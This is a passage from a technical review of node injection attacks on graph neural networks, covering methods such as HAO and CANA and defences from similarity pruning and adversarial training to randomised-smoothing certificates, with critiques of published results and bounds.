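Sun and colleagues conclude that the attacked graph stays very similar to the original, but they warn that the attack becomes more noticeable as more nodes are injected. Adding 1% more nodes barely changed the graph's statistics but lowered the GCN's accuracy by six points. Even the larger changes at 10% would be hard to use for detection. Real graphs also change without an attack, so a defender would have to know how much the Gini coefficient normally varies, and still couldn't tell from a suspicious value which nodes to delete.

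The Pubmed results also probably contain a mistake. The Gini coefficient, the entropy and the exponent all differ from their clean values with 2% more nodes, but match them exactly with 5% more.

The triangle counts are more useful to a defender when divided by the number of nodes. NIPA adds no links between real nodes, so every new triangle contains at least one injected node. On Cora-ML, 281 injected nodes created 54 triangles. If each new triangle contains exactly one injected node, that is about 0.2 per injected node, while the average real node belongs to 1.7. The gap is smaller on Citeseer (0.6 and 1.5) and Pubmed (1.2 and 1.9). Many real nodes belong to no triangle, so a low count would not expose any single injected node, but it might expose a large batch of new nodes whose neighbours are rarely linked to each other.

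These statistics also ignore features. Chen and colleagues point out that shuffling the features among the nodes would entirely change the meaning of the graph without altering the degree distribution. NIPA illustrates the problem, because its noisy features are easy to recognise even where the links look ordinary.

### Degree and features

A node's number of links is its easiest property to check, and most KDD Cup defences checked it. NIPA matches the average for real nodes, but many attacks don't. In their experiments on unnoticeable attacks, Chen and colleagues allowed up to 20 links per injected node on Cora, where real nodes average 3.84. On Computers, a network of products that customers buy together, the limit was 150 and the average 35.76. The 60 nodes injected into Cora increased its number of nodes by only 2.24% but could increase its number of links by 23.31%. Some real nodes also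 have 20 links, but it would be unusual for 60 such nodes to appear at once.

Features are harder to judge because a node can have an abnormal combination of normal values. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, measured the distance from each node's features to those of the most similar real node. On a sample of ogbn-products, the average distance was 0.73 for real nodes and 23.44 for nodes injected by G-NIA, a trained generator that the same group had published a year earlier. Each injected value was limited to between −20 and 20, well inside the real range of −74.70 to 152.71, but no real product had a similar combination of values. Nodes injected by projected gradient descent and TDGIA were closer to real ones, with average distances of 3.21 and 3.52.

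### Similarity to neighbours

Linked nodes tend to resemble each other. A medical paper mostly cites other medical papers, and one that suddenly gains many links to linguistics would look odd. This tendency is called homophily. Many definitions count how often neighbours share a label, but an attacker doesn't know all the labels, so Chen and colleagues define the homophily of a node $u$ by features:

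$$h_u = \frac{r_u \cdot X_u}{\lVert r_u\rVert\,\lVert X_u\rVert}, \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\,X_j.$$

The vector $r_u$ is the GCN's weighted sum of the neighbours' features, excluding the node itself. The first formula is the cosine similarity between this sum and the node's own features. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, regardless of their lengths.

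Optimising an injected node for damage tends to make it less similar to its target. The target's features usually support its correct label, and each step of the attack moves the injected node's features away from those that support that label.

Chen and colleagues prove this for an idealised graph in which every node's features encode its class. With $C$ classes, a node's features are 1 for its own class and $-1/(C-1)$ for each of the others. The injected node starts as a scaled-down copy of a node from another class, as in their theorem on injection and modification, and its similarity to the target never rises between steps. With three classes, the similarity starts at −0.50 and can fall to −0.82 before the features reach the limits of their permitted range. With two classes, it starts at −1 and cannot fall further.

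### Link pruning and the second theorem

A homophily defender uses this loss of similarity to counter the attack. The best-known example is GNNGuard (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020). In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the model compares the vectors of linked nodes before each layer. It ignores links whose cosine similarity is at or below a threshold, usually 0.1, and gives the most weight to the most similar of the remaining neighbours.

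GNNGuard's original code compares every pair of nodes, which is too slow for large graphs, so Chen and colleagues wrote a faster version that compares only linked pairs. They also built RGAT, which ignores links between nodes with dissimilar features and weights the remaining neighbours equally. On the clean Cora graph, the faster GNNGuard was 84.45% accurate and an ordinary GCN 84.99%. Averaged over all the attacks in the study, GNNGuard was 64.27% accurate and the GCN 36.62%. Pruning therefore lowered accuracy by about half a point on the clean graph and raised it by nearly 28 points under attack.

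Their second theorem states that pruning reverses the advantage of injection over modification. Let $G'_{\text{mod}}$ be the graph after a modification attack that only adds links, and let $\mathcal{M}_2(G'_{\text{mod}})$ be the graph in which an injected node with optimised features replaces each added link. Let $s_G$ be the lowest similarity between any two linked nodes in the original graph, and let the defender $g$ remove every link with a similarity of $s_G$ or less. Then

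$$\mathcal{L}\left(g(\mathcal{M}_2(G'_{\text{mod}}))\right) - \mathcal{L}\left(g(G'_{\text{mod}})\right) \ge 0.$$

A lower loss means more damage, so the injection attack does no more harm than the modification attack. The theorem assumes that the graph has no isolated nodes, that the attacker uses a linear surrogate and projected gradient descent, and that features encode the class as described above. The last assumption is very strong, because a model could then predict every label from the features alone.

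The proof compares both attacks with the defender's similarity threshold. The optimised injected node is at most as similar to the target as the node that the modification attack links to the target. If both similarities are below the threshold, the defender removes both links. If only the injected node's similarity is below it, only the modification attack survives. If neither is below it, both links survive. Chen and colleagues argue only that this last case is unlikely, because the attacker would have kept optimising until the similarity was lower. Their argument does not cover an attacker who deliberately stops earlier.

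The theorem also shows less than it seems to. With the assumed features, two nodes have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same class and $-1/(C-1)$ if they don't. If the original graph has any link between classes, $s_G$ equals $-1/(C-1)$, and the defender removes every link between classes, including those that the modification attack added. Both attacks then fail, so the inequality holds only as an equality. If the defender kept links with a similarity of exactly $s_G$, the modification attack would still work and, with three or more classes, the injection attack would not. This is presumably the intended result, and it matches the experiments, in which injection did almost no damage to GNNGuard while modification still changed some predictions.

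The same paper also gives a result for a single injected node linked to its target, which amounts to a simple robustness certificate. The more links the target has, and the more it resembles its neighbours, the more the injected node must differ from the target to change the prediction. The attacker is therefore easiest to notice when the target is hardest to flip.

### Rewarding similarity

The obvious way round a homophily defender is to keep injected nodes similar to their neighbours. Chen and colleagues argue against a strict limit, because ordinary optimisation ignores similarity, and deleting every link that broke the limit would delete all the injected ones. Their harmonious adversarial objective, or HAO, instead adds a reward for similarity to the attack loss:

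$$\mathcal{L}^{h} = \mathcal{L} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{inj}}|}\sum_{w \in V_{\text{inj}}} h_w.$$

Here $V_{\text{inj}}$ is the set of injected nodes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of similarity relative to damage. Because cosine similarity has a gradient, HAO works with any attack that optimises features by gradient descent. The reward could also guide the choice of links, but using it that way gave worse results, so the experiments used it only for features.

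A small example shows what the attacker gains and loses. Suppose the target has features (1, 0) and two neighbours, each with features (0.8, 0.6). The model averages all three nodes' features and predicts the first class if the first number is larger, and the second class otherwise. The mean is (0.87, 0.40), so the model predicts the first class. The target's homophily is 0.80.

The attacker links each injected node only to the target and gives it a feature vector $(x_1, x_2)$ of length 1. The node does more harm the larger $x_2 - x_1$ is, and its similarity to the target is $x_1$. The attacker therefore minimises $(x_1 - x_2) - \lambda x_1$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on similarity, and the best vector points in the direction $(\lambda - 1,\ 1)$. Before the attack, the first coordinates of the target and its neighbours sum to 1.4 more than their second coordinates, and the injected nodes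 have to overcome this difference.

| $\lambda$ | Injected features | Similarity to target | Nodes needed without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (−0.45, 0.89) | −0.45 | 2 |
| 1.01 | (0.01, 1.00) | 0.01 | 2 |
| 1.5 | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.45 | 4 |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | No number is enough |

Without the reward, a single injected node changes the mean to (0.473, 0.477), which barely flips the label. But its similarity is negative, so a defender who removes links with a similarity of 0 or less restores the original prediction. With $\lambda$ slightly above 1, the defender's rule keeps the injected nodes' links, but the attacker needs two nodes instead of one, which change the mean to (0.52, 0.64).

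Neither attack hides its effect on the target, whose homophily falls from 0.80 to 0.42 with the single node and to 0.45 with the two similar ones. A defender who checks nodes instead of links could notice both. More similar injected nodes would lower the target's homophily less, but flipping the label always pushes it below 0.71, because the neighbours' second coordinates must add up to more than their first ones. HAO does not directly prevent this, since it rewards the homophily of the injected nodes and not that of the targets.

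A defender could stop the attack by raising the threshold to 0.75. Both real links would survive, and any injected node similar enough to pass would have a larger first coordinate than second, so it would support the correct label. This works only because the real neighbours are so similar. If their similarity were 0.3, the same threshold would remove them.

### Results against 38 models

Chen and colleagues tested five attacks, with and without HAO, on six graphs and against 38 models. The models are built on six basic designs: GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT, RobustGCN, GNNGuard and RGAT. Most add layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network, or adversarial training, which exposes the model to small harmful changes while it learns. Only twelve of the 38 prune links by similarity.

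The table shows how TDGIA performed when all test nodes were targets. For each graph, the first row gives the accuracy of the better basic homophily defender (GNNGuard or RGAT), and the second gives the best result among models that combine several defences. The last column gives the accuracy of a perceptron, which ignores links.

| Graph and model | Clean | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
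| Cora, homophily defender | 85.74% | 83.44% | 56.95% | 61.75% |
| Cora, combined defences | 87.29% | 85.72% | 79.45% | 61.75% |
| Citeseer, homophily defender | 74.85% | 74.76% | 60.91% | 65.55% |
| Citeseer, combined defences | 75.87% | 75.26% | 72.51% | 65.55% |
| Computers, homophily defender | 93.17% | 88.32% | 74.77% | 84.14% |
| Computers, combined defences | 93.32% | 91.40% | 90.42% | 84.14% |
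| ogbn-arxiv, homophily defender | 70.77% | 64.49% | 49.36% | 52.49% |
| ogbn-arxiv, combined defences | 71.40% | 70.97% | 63.57% | 52.49% |

Without HAO, the basic homophily defenders lost 0.1 to 6.3 points of accuracy. With it, they became less accurate than a perceptron that ignores the graph. This suggests that much of their apparent robustness depended on attacks not keeping injected nodes similar to their neighbours. The combined defences did much better, beating the perceptron on all four graphs. HAO weakens pruning but does not make it useless, since the best combined defence still pruned links on Citeseer, Computers and ogbn-arxiv, and on Cora the best pruning model was only 1.5 points behind one that did not prune.

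The strongest attack on homophily defenders on Cora was ATDGIA with HAO, which reduced their accuracy to 42.18%. TDGIA tends to favour targets with confident predictions. ATDGIA corrects this by multiplying the degree-based score by $1 - p_v$, where $p_v$ is the surrogate's probability for the recorded label, and setting the score to zero once the surrogate misclassifies the target. The attacker therefore links injected nodes to uncertain targets first.

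When results were averaged over all 38 models, HAO made the attack stronger in 39 of 40 comparisons, by 0.2 to about 10 points, and made no difference in the other. The average would favour HAO less if it included fewer homophily defenders. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HAO reduces the damage to undefended models. It can also weaken attacks on defended models that don't prune links. MetaGIA, another gradient-based attack, lowered the accuracy of a GCN with layer normalisation and adversarial training to 59.18% on Cora, but only to 67.00% with HAO.

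This trade-off led Liu and colleagues to design QUGIA, which starts from a copy of the target's features and so needs no separate reward.

### Camouflage trained against a discriminator

HAO hides one particular sign of injection. Tao and colleagues' method, CANA, which can be added to existing attacks, instead trains the attack against a discriminator, a neural network trained to detect any difference between injected and real nodes. The discriminator receives a node's ego network (the node and everything within two links of it, with all the features and links) and estimates the probability $D$ that the central node is real.

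The attacker first trains the discriminator on ego networks of both kinds by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\log D(G_v)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G'_w)\right)\right],$$

where $v$ is a real node, $w$ is an injected one, and $G_v$ and $G'_w$ are their ego networks. The attack then takes a step to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\log D(G'_w)\right] + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}.$$

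The second term contributes $2.30\alpha$ if the discriminator gives an injected node a 10% chance of being real, but only $0.69\alpha$ if it gives a 50% chance. Training alternates between the two networks, so the discriminator learns to recognise the latest injected nodes. The last term rewards differences among the injected nodes, because otherwise the attack might produce hundreds of copies of one convincing node. Wang and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2018.

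Tao and colleagues used five standard anomaly detectors, which look for unusual data without having seen any examples of attacks. On ogbn-products, the detectors found 98% of the nodes that G-NIA injected and 91% of those it injected when combined with HAO. The table shows misclassification rates on a sample of the Reddit graph. The first column is the average over the five detectors, after each had deleted the nodes it flagged. The second is the rate for GNNGuard without a detector.

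| Attack | After anomaly detection | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.2% | 17.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 12.2% | 24.8% |
| with HAO | 12.9% | 52.2% |
| with CANA | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| TDGIA | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| with HAO | 8.7% | 50.5% |
| with CANA | 30.4% | 25.8% |
| G-NIA | 8.2% | 18.0% |
| with HAO | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| with CANA | 48.2% | 24.0% |

CANA was far better than HAO at avoiding the detectors. Against GNNGuard, however, HAO did more damage in two of the three cases, and CANA made TDGIA slightly weaker. So preparing for one kind of check doesn't guarantee that an attacker will get past another.

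After filtering, G-NIA's misclassification rate was 8.15% with every detector, the same rate the group had reported for the unattacked graph in its earlier paper. The detectors had apparently removed every injected node that affected classification. With no attack, the rate after filtering was higher, at 9.2%, probably because the detectors delete some real nodes when there are no injected ones to find.

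HAO sometimes made injected nodes easier to detect. On ogbn-products, it increased the distance between TDGIA's injected nodes and their closest real counterparts from 3.52 to 10.87, probably because cosine similarity ignores vector length. A node with the features (10, 0) has perfect similarity to one with (1, 0), but an anomaly detector would register that its first value is ten times as large. With CANA, the distance was 1.50.

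To compare whole groups of nodes, Tao and colleagues turn each ego network into a vector and measure how far the injected vectors are from the real ones as a group. If each vector had only one entry, their measure would be

$$(\mu_r - \mu_m)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_m)^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the real nodes ($r$) and the injected nodes ($m$). On ogbn-products, CANA reduced this distance for G-NIA from 26,750 to 100, while HAO reduced it only to 5,067. On ogbn-arxiv, CANA achieved much less. The distance fell from 2,218 to 1,524, and the misclassification rate, averaged over the five detectors and two defended models, rose only from 32.5% to 35.4%. Without an attack it was 30.8%.

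CANA may be less effective in practice than its results suggest. The attacker injected one node for every target, and a fifth of all nodes were targets. On ogbn-arxiv this meant 33,869 new nodes, an increase that any administrator would notice. The detectors also examined vectors representing the ego networks rather than the raw graph. These vectors probably came from the same network that CANA uses to keep its injected nodes diverse, in which case the attack was partly trained on the same kind of input the detectors received. Finally, the detectors were trained without any injected nodes, whereas a platform that has caught earlier attackers could train its detectors on their accounts.

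It is also unclear which part of CANA contributes most. On ogbn-products, G-NIA with the full method had an average misclassification rate of 50.92%. Tao and colleagues report that removing the discriminator's term lowered this to 48.87% and removing the diversity term lowered it to 33.70%. They conclude that the discriminator matters more, even though removing the diversity term caused the larger drop. Either the two numbers are in the wrong order, or most of the benefit comes from making the injected nodes differ from one another.

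As with HAO, hiding the injected nodes limits the damage they can do. On ogbn-products, G-NIA caused about 99% of targets to be misclassified without detection, roughly twice its rate with CANA under detection. Putting too much weight on camouflage ($\alpha = 5$) also reduced the damage under detection, because the injected nodes became almost harmless. Tao and colleagues suggest that attackers first inject 1% of their nodes without camouflage and add it only if these fail. This assumes that the attacker can see the new predictions, and the first nodes could alert the defender before the main attack begins.

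### Graphs where real neighbours differ

Similarity is a useful sign only if real neighbours are similar. Tao and colleagues object that HAO is unsuitable for graphs without homophily, where an injected node that closely resembles its neighbours could itself look strange. Chen and colleagues report two measures of homophily for each of their graphs. The label measure reflects how often linked nodes share a label, and the feature measure is the average of $h_u$.

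| Graph | Label homophily | Feature homophily |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Chameleon | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Squirrel | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| KDD Cup | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Computers | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Reddit | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The two measures often give different results. On Reddit, linked posts usually belong to the same community, but their features have little in common. In Chameleon, neighbours have similar features but mostly different labels.

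Chen and colleagues also tested HAO on Chameleon and Squirrel to see whether it works without homophily, and were surprised that it did. With HAO, TDGIA lowered the best homophily defender's accuracy from 61.95% to 46.36% on Chameleon and from 35.66% to 31.51% on Squirrel. The researchers suggest that the models may learn a hidden form of homophily from the pattern of labels around each node. A simpler explanation is that HAO and the defenders both use features, which are about as similar between neighbours in these graphs as in Cora. The test therefore does not answer the objection, which concerns graphs with dissimilar features. HAO was also less reliable here than on the main graphs. Averaged over all the models, it weakened projected gradient descent, raising accuracy from 33.24% to 38.00% on Chameleon and from 26.03% to 26.37% on Squirrel.

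Pruning dissimilar neighbours is harder in the Computers and Reddit datasets, where average feature homophily is 0.31. A strict threshold would remove many real links, so a defender has to choose a low one. Chen and colleagues used 0.15 for GNNGuard. An attacker can meet such a threshold and still do nearly as much damage. In a graph where neighbours normally differ, such as one that links customers to shops, pruning could even remove the most informative links.

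A fairer test would compare injected nodes' similarity to their neighbours with that of real nodes, rather than favour the highest possible similarity. Chen and colleagues' formal definition of unnoticeability does this by requiring the distribution of homophily in the attacked graph to stay within a fixed distance of the original. HAO only approximates this definition, because its reward keeps growing as similarity rises. On Reddit, a group of injected nodes with a homophily of 0.9 would pass every pruning rule and still stand out against an average of 0.31. CANA fits the definition better because its discriminator can penalise nodes that are too similar to their neighbours as well as those that are not similar enough.

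A defender who keeps earlier copies of the graph may still detect an attack that matches the overall distribution. In the two-dimensional example, the target's homophily of 0.45 might be normal for the graph as a whole, but it was 0.80 before two new nodes linked to the target. Real nodes also gain unusual neighbours, so checking for such changes would raise false alarms, and none of these studies measured how many.

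## Defences and certified guarantees

Pruning dissimilar neighbours protects a model only until attackers make their injected nodes similar to the targets. Other defences train the model on attacked graphs, limit how much any one neighbour can contribute, or keep suspicious nodes out of the graph. Defenders can also use randomised smoothing to prove that some predictions will not change, but the proofs cover only small attacks.

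### Adversarial training and normalisation

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, adapted adversarial training to node injection:

1. Train the model on the clean graph for a few rounds.
2. Inject nodes into the training graph and take ten gradient steps on their features, so that the current model misclassifies as many training nodes as possible.
3. Update the model's weights so that it labels the training nodes correctly despite the injected ones.
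4. Discard the injected nodes and return to step 2, until the loss stops falling.

If $T$ is the set of training nodes and $\ell_v$ is the model's loss on node $v$, the defender is approximately solving

$$\min_W \max_{X_{\text{inj}}} \sum_{v \in T} \ell_v(W, X_{\text{inj}}).$$

The ten steps only approximate the inner maximum, and they make each weight update about eleven times as expensive.

Layer normalisation takes less computation. It subtracts the mean from each node's vector and divides by the standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Giving an injected node larger values than its neighbours therefore doesn't help the attacker, but the pattern of its features can still do harm. Zheng and colleagues normalise the input features and the output of every layer except the last.

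Their benchmark trains each model on trusted data, then injects nodes around targets that the model has not seen. The attacker may inject 60 nodes with 20 links each into Cora, 90 with 20 links each into Citeseer, and 1,500 with 100 links each into the KDD Cup graph. Cora and Citeseer have continuous features here, so the results are not comparable with those for the binary versions. The table shows accuracy over all targets. SPEIT won the attack contest at KDD Cup 2020. RobustGCN is a defended model described below.

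| Graph and model | Clean | TDGIA | SPEIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, RobustGCN | 84.83% | 74.58% | 79.85% |
| Cora, RobustGCN with adversarial training | 86.07% | 84.43% | 85.21% |
| Cora, GCN with layer normalisation | 83.58% | 72.58% | 59.45% |
| Cora, GAT with GNNGuard | 65.67% | 65.67% | 65.67% |
| Citeseer, RobustGCN | 73.16% | 56.69% | 59.32% |
| Citeseer, RobustGCN with adversarial training | 75.03% | 71.75% | 71.30% |
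| Citeseer, SGC with layer normalisation | 75.44% | 59.76% | 53.64% |
| KDD Cup, GAT | 68.02% | 56.63% | 63.58% |
| KDD Cup, GAT with layer normalisation | 68.47% | 59.69% | 64.02% |
| KDD Cup, GAT with adversarial training | 67.93% | 67.69% | 68.04% |

Adversarial training was the most effective defence on all three graphs and barely reduced clean accuracy. On the KDD Cup graph, it reduced GAT's accuracy loss under TDGIA from 11.4 points to 0.2. Layer normalisation helped much less, and on Cora and Citeseer the normalised models still lost more than 20 points under SPEIT.

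GNNGuard's accuracy on Cora was the same with and without injected nodes. But it was about 20 points below that of the best models, which suggests that GNNGuard also discarded many useful links.

Adversarial training does not suit every model. A GIN trained this way fell in accuracy from 67.82% to 44.71% on Citeseer under SPEIT, while one with layer normalisation kept 52.82%. The first figure varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.62 points.

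The test attacks were larger than the attacks used in training. On these graphs, both used the same feature range and the same number of links per injected node, but the test attacks injected three times as many nodes. They also had half as many targets, because 60% of the nodes are for training and 30% for testing. They therefore had about six times as many injected nodes per target, but the best models still lost little accuracy.

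Most of the damage fell on targets with few links. Zheng and colleagues divided the targets into three groups by number of links. In the lowest KDD Cup group, which averaged two links per target, TDGIA lowered the undefended GAT's accuracy from 59.88% to 42.40%. In the highest group, which averaged 13, accuracy fell only from 75.76% to 75.03%.

### Limiting each neighbour's influence

A model can also limit the influence of outliers when it combines a node's neighbours. RobustGCN represents each node by a mean and a variance instead of a single vector, and gives less weight to neighbours with a high variance. This was not enough by itself in the benchmark, where RobustGCN lost 16 points on Citeseer under TDGIA.

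Robust aggregation replaces the average with a statistic such as the median. In the earlier example with one feature per node, one target has the value 1.0 and neighbours with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and another has the value 1.0 and a single neighbour with 0.4. The attacker injects nodes with the value −1, and the model labels a target negative if the median is below zero.

| Injected nodes | Median, target with three neighbours | Median, target with one neighbour |
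|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

Flipping the better-connected target now takes four injected nodes instead of three. The median's advantage grows if the attacker is allowed to use more extreme values. If features could go as low as −3, one injected node would flip the mean, but flipping the median would still take four.

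The target with one neighbour gains nothing from the median, because two injected nodes make up half of its inputs and flip it under either rule. A median removes the advantage an attacker gets from extreme values but not the advantage from injecting more nodes, so it helps least with the poorly connected targets that TDGIA tends to attack.

A plain median also discards much of the information in ordinary neighbourhoods. Geisler and colleagues use a smoother alternative, a weighted average in which inputs far from the others count for less. An attacker can respond by giving fake nodes features close enough to the real ones to avoid being down-weighted, much as HAO does to evade pruning.

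### Screening new nodes

If a defence removes injected nodes before the model uses them, their features and links cannot affect its predictions. The degree filters at KDD Cup and the anomaly detectors used to test CANA both took this approach.

How well screening works depends on what the defender already knows. In KDD Cup 2020, the target nodes were in the graph during training. Zheng and colleagues point out that a defender could therefore memorise the genuine nodes and identify every other node as injected. Their benchmark removes this shortcut because a real platform keeps gaining genuine users after training.

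False alarms matter when a defence deletes suspected nodes, because genuine nodes can far outnumber injected ones. In the KDD Cup test, about 198,000 genuine nodes arrive together with 1,500 injected ones. A detector that caught 90% of the injected nodes and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones would flag 1,350 injected nodes and about 9,900 genuine ones, so nearly nine out of ten deleted nodes would be genuine.

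A platform that has kept a trusted earlier copy of its graph can use that copy to classify existing users, and no later injection can affect the result. However, the classification would leave out recent genuine links, and new users could not be classified. As a compromise, the platform could include new accounts only after a delay, but a patient attacker could wait until the delay had passed.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

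The optimised attacks in the benchmark all used an undefended GCN as the surrogate, so they exploited that GCN's weaknesses. A defended model may have withstood them simply because it had different weaknesses. Accuracy under these attacks is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack within the same budget.

Attacks can do much more damage when they are adapted to a defence or query the defended model directly. Once HAO had adapted TDGIA to pruning, the basic homophily defenders became less accurate than a perceptron. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 tests, QUGIA, which queried the defended models, did far more damage to them than TDGIA, which used a surrogate.

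Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. They respond by averaging over many attacks, which does not help if none of the attacks is designed against the defence. The near-zero losses of the adversarially trained GAT would be stronger evidence of robustness if an attacker had computed gradients through that model.

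The usual attacks sometimes cannot calculate the gradients they rely on. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) studied models in which every node can exchange information with every other node. One of these models, Graphormer, learns a separate vector for each number of links a node can have and a separate weight for each distance between nodes. Because it has no vector for a node with 3.4 links, an attacker cannot gradually strengthen a link and measure how the loss changes.

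Foth and colleagues replace such parts with continuous versions that give the same predictions on ordinary graphs. For a node with 3.4 links, they combine 60% of the vector for three links with 40% of the vector for four. For distances, they treat a link with a probability of 0.1 as ten steps long, so an unlikely link barely shortens any path. The attacker optimises with these versions and then attacks the original model.

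The node injection attacks, which used full knowledge of the models, could halve graph classification accuracy by changing 2% of the links. Without continuous versions of the models, an evaluator might have mistaken missing gradients for robustness. Adversarial training with the same attacks made the models substantially more robust.

### Certificates by randomised smoothing

No set of tests can rule out a stronger attack. A robustness certificate can, within a stated budget, and randomised smoothing provides one for almost any model:

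1. Make a random copy of the graph by deleting each node with probability $p_n$ and each link with probability $p_e$. A deleted node loses all its links but keeps its features, so the model can still label it.
2. Let the model label the target in this copy.
3. Repeat this many times and output the label with the most votes.
4. Calculate how many injected nodes could take part without overturning the vote.

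The last step relies on the fact that random deletion also affects injected nodes. Suppose $p_n = 0.4$, $p_e = 0.6$, and each injected node has one link. An injected node can influence a copy only if the node and its link both survive, which happens in $0.6 \times 0.4 = 24\%$ of copies. In the other 76%, it is isolated and can do nothing. More generally, $\rho$ injected nodes with $\tau$ links each are all isolated with a probability of at least

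$$s = \left(p_n + (1 - p_n)\,p_e^{\,\tau}\right)^{\rho}.$$

In those copies, the votes are distributed as they would be without an attack. For the rest, the defender assumes the worst, which is that every vote goes to the runner-up. If the leading label has a share $p_A$ of the clean votes and the runner-up has $p_B$, their shares under attack satisfy

$$p'_A \ge s\,p_A, \qquad p'_B \le s\,p_B + (1 - s).$$

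The prediction is safe if the lower limit for A exceeds the upper limit for B, or equivalently if $s\,(p_A - p_B + 1) > 1$. The next table applies this condition to a target with 85% of its clean votes for A and 10% for B.

| Injected nodes | All isolated | Lowest share for A | Highest share for B | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 64.6% | 31.6% | Yes |
| 2 | 57.8% | 49.1% | 48.0% | Yes |
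| 3 | 43.9% | 37.3% | 60.5% | No |

The calculation does not use the injected nodes' features or links, so the attacker may choose both freely. But even a unanimous vote cannot be certified once $s$ falls to one half.

The defender can only estimate the vote shares by sampling. For evasion attacks, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (*Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, 2023) sampled 100,000 random graphs and calculated statistical bounds on the shares, with an error level of 1%. The model abstained if the vote was too close.

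The main idea was to delete nodes as well as links. Earlier smoothing methods for graphs deleted only links, so an injected node was cut off only if each of its links was deleted separately. If each link is deleted with probability $p_e = 0.8$, a node with five links loses all of them in only 33% of copies, too few to certify anything. If the defender also deletes each node with probability $p_n = 0.9$, the injected node is removed or cut off in 93% of copies.

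### An error in the published bound

Lai and colleagues replace $p_e$ in the formula above with $p_e + p_n - p_e p_n$, because a link also disappears when the real node at its other end does. In the example with one link, this raises the probability of isolation from 76% to 85.6% and seems to allow more injected nodes.

However, the change makes the bound invalid. If the real node at the other end is the target, deleting the target also removes its real neighbours, so these copies don't have the usual distribution of votes.

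For example, suppose a target with many links gets label A when it has only real neighbours, and label B when it has no neighbours or an injected one. With $p_n = 0.4$, the clean vote is 60% to 40% for A. The published condition gives $0.856 \times (0.6 - 0.4 + 1) = 1.03$, so it certifies the target against one injected node with one link. But an injected node linked to the target reaches it in 24% of the copies that still contain the target. This moves 14.4% of all votes to B, which wins by 54.4% to 45.6%. The more cautious formula gives 0.91, so it correctly does not certify the prediction.

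### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model labels correctly and whose labels it can guarantee. The table shows Lai and colleagues' figures for injected nodes with up to five links each.

| Attack and graph | Clean | 3 injected nodes | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, Cora-ML | 73.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| Evasion, Citeseer | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
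| Poisoning, Cora-ML | 81.9% | 66.6% | 58.7% | 55.4% |
| Poisoning, Citeseer | 71.7% | 53.0% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Smoothing that deleted only links could not certify any node against three injected nodes in either setting.

Certified accuracy against evasion hardly falls as the budget grows, but an ordinary GCN in the same study was more accurate, at 81.6% on Cora-ML and 70.0% on Citeseer. A perceptron, which is immune to evasion by injection, reached 69.1% and 66.0%. With ten injected nodes, certified accuracy is 3.8 points above the perceptron's on Cora-ML and only 0.6 points above it on Citeseer.

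The two are so close because the deletion rates are high. Lai and colleagues obtained their useful evasion certificates with both rates above 0.7. The target then loses all its links in more than 70% of copies, and the model must label it from the target's features alone. Those features never change, so these copies all get the same label, which always wins the vote. The error in the bound is harmless here because no number of injected nodes could outvote these copies, but the final prediction also does not depend on the target's neighbours. The advantage over the perceptron presumably comes from training, when the model still receives some links.

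Poisoning is harder to certify because the injected nodes can change the model. The defender has to train a separate model on each random graph, and Lai and colleagues trained 1,000. In their better variant, shown in the table, a model abstains whenever the target has no links left, so the neighbours influence the vote. Clean accuracy is about as high as for an ordinary GCN.

This guarantee is less secure than it appears in the table. It assumes the attacker adds no more links to a node than the node already had, so a target with one link can gain at most one injected neighbour. It also uses the faulty isolation probability, this time without the protection of a fixed majority.

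In another test on Cora-ML, Lai and colleagues report that 42.9% of nodes were certified against 20 injected nodes with $p_n = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.1$. That result is also inconsistent, because their formula can certify nodes against at most 18 injected nodes at those rates. The poisoning figures therefore need recalculating before anyone relies on them.

That test also compared the guarantees with accuracy under an actual attack. With 50 nodes injected by HAO, the variant that abstains was 76.2% accurate on Cora-ML, almost the same as an ordinary GCN at 76.4%, but its reported certified accuracy was only 2.1%. A smoothed model with lower deletion rates kept 80.8% accuracy, although it could not certify any nodes. Smoothing can thus be a useful defence even at settings where it offers no guarantee.

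Lai and colleagues also applied the method to film recommendations. On MovieLens, a dataset with 943 users, about 21% of the recommended films matched the users' actual choices. Against ten fake users with ten ratings each, the certificate guaranteed a match for only 1.8% of them.

### Collective certificates

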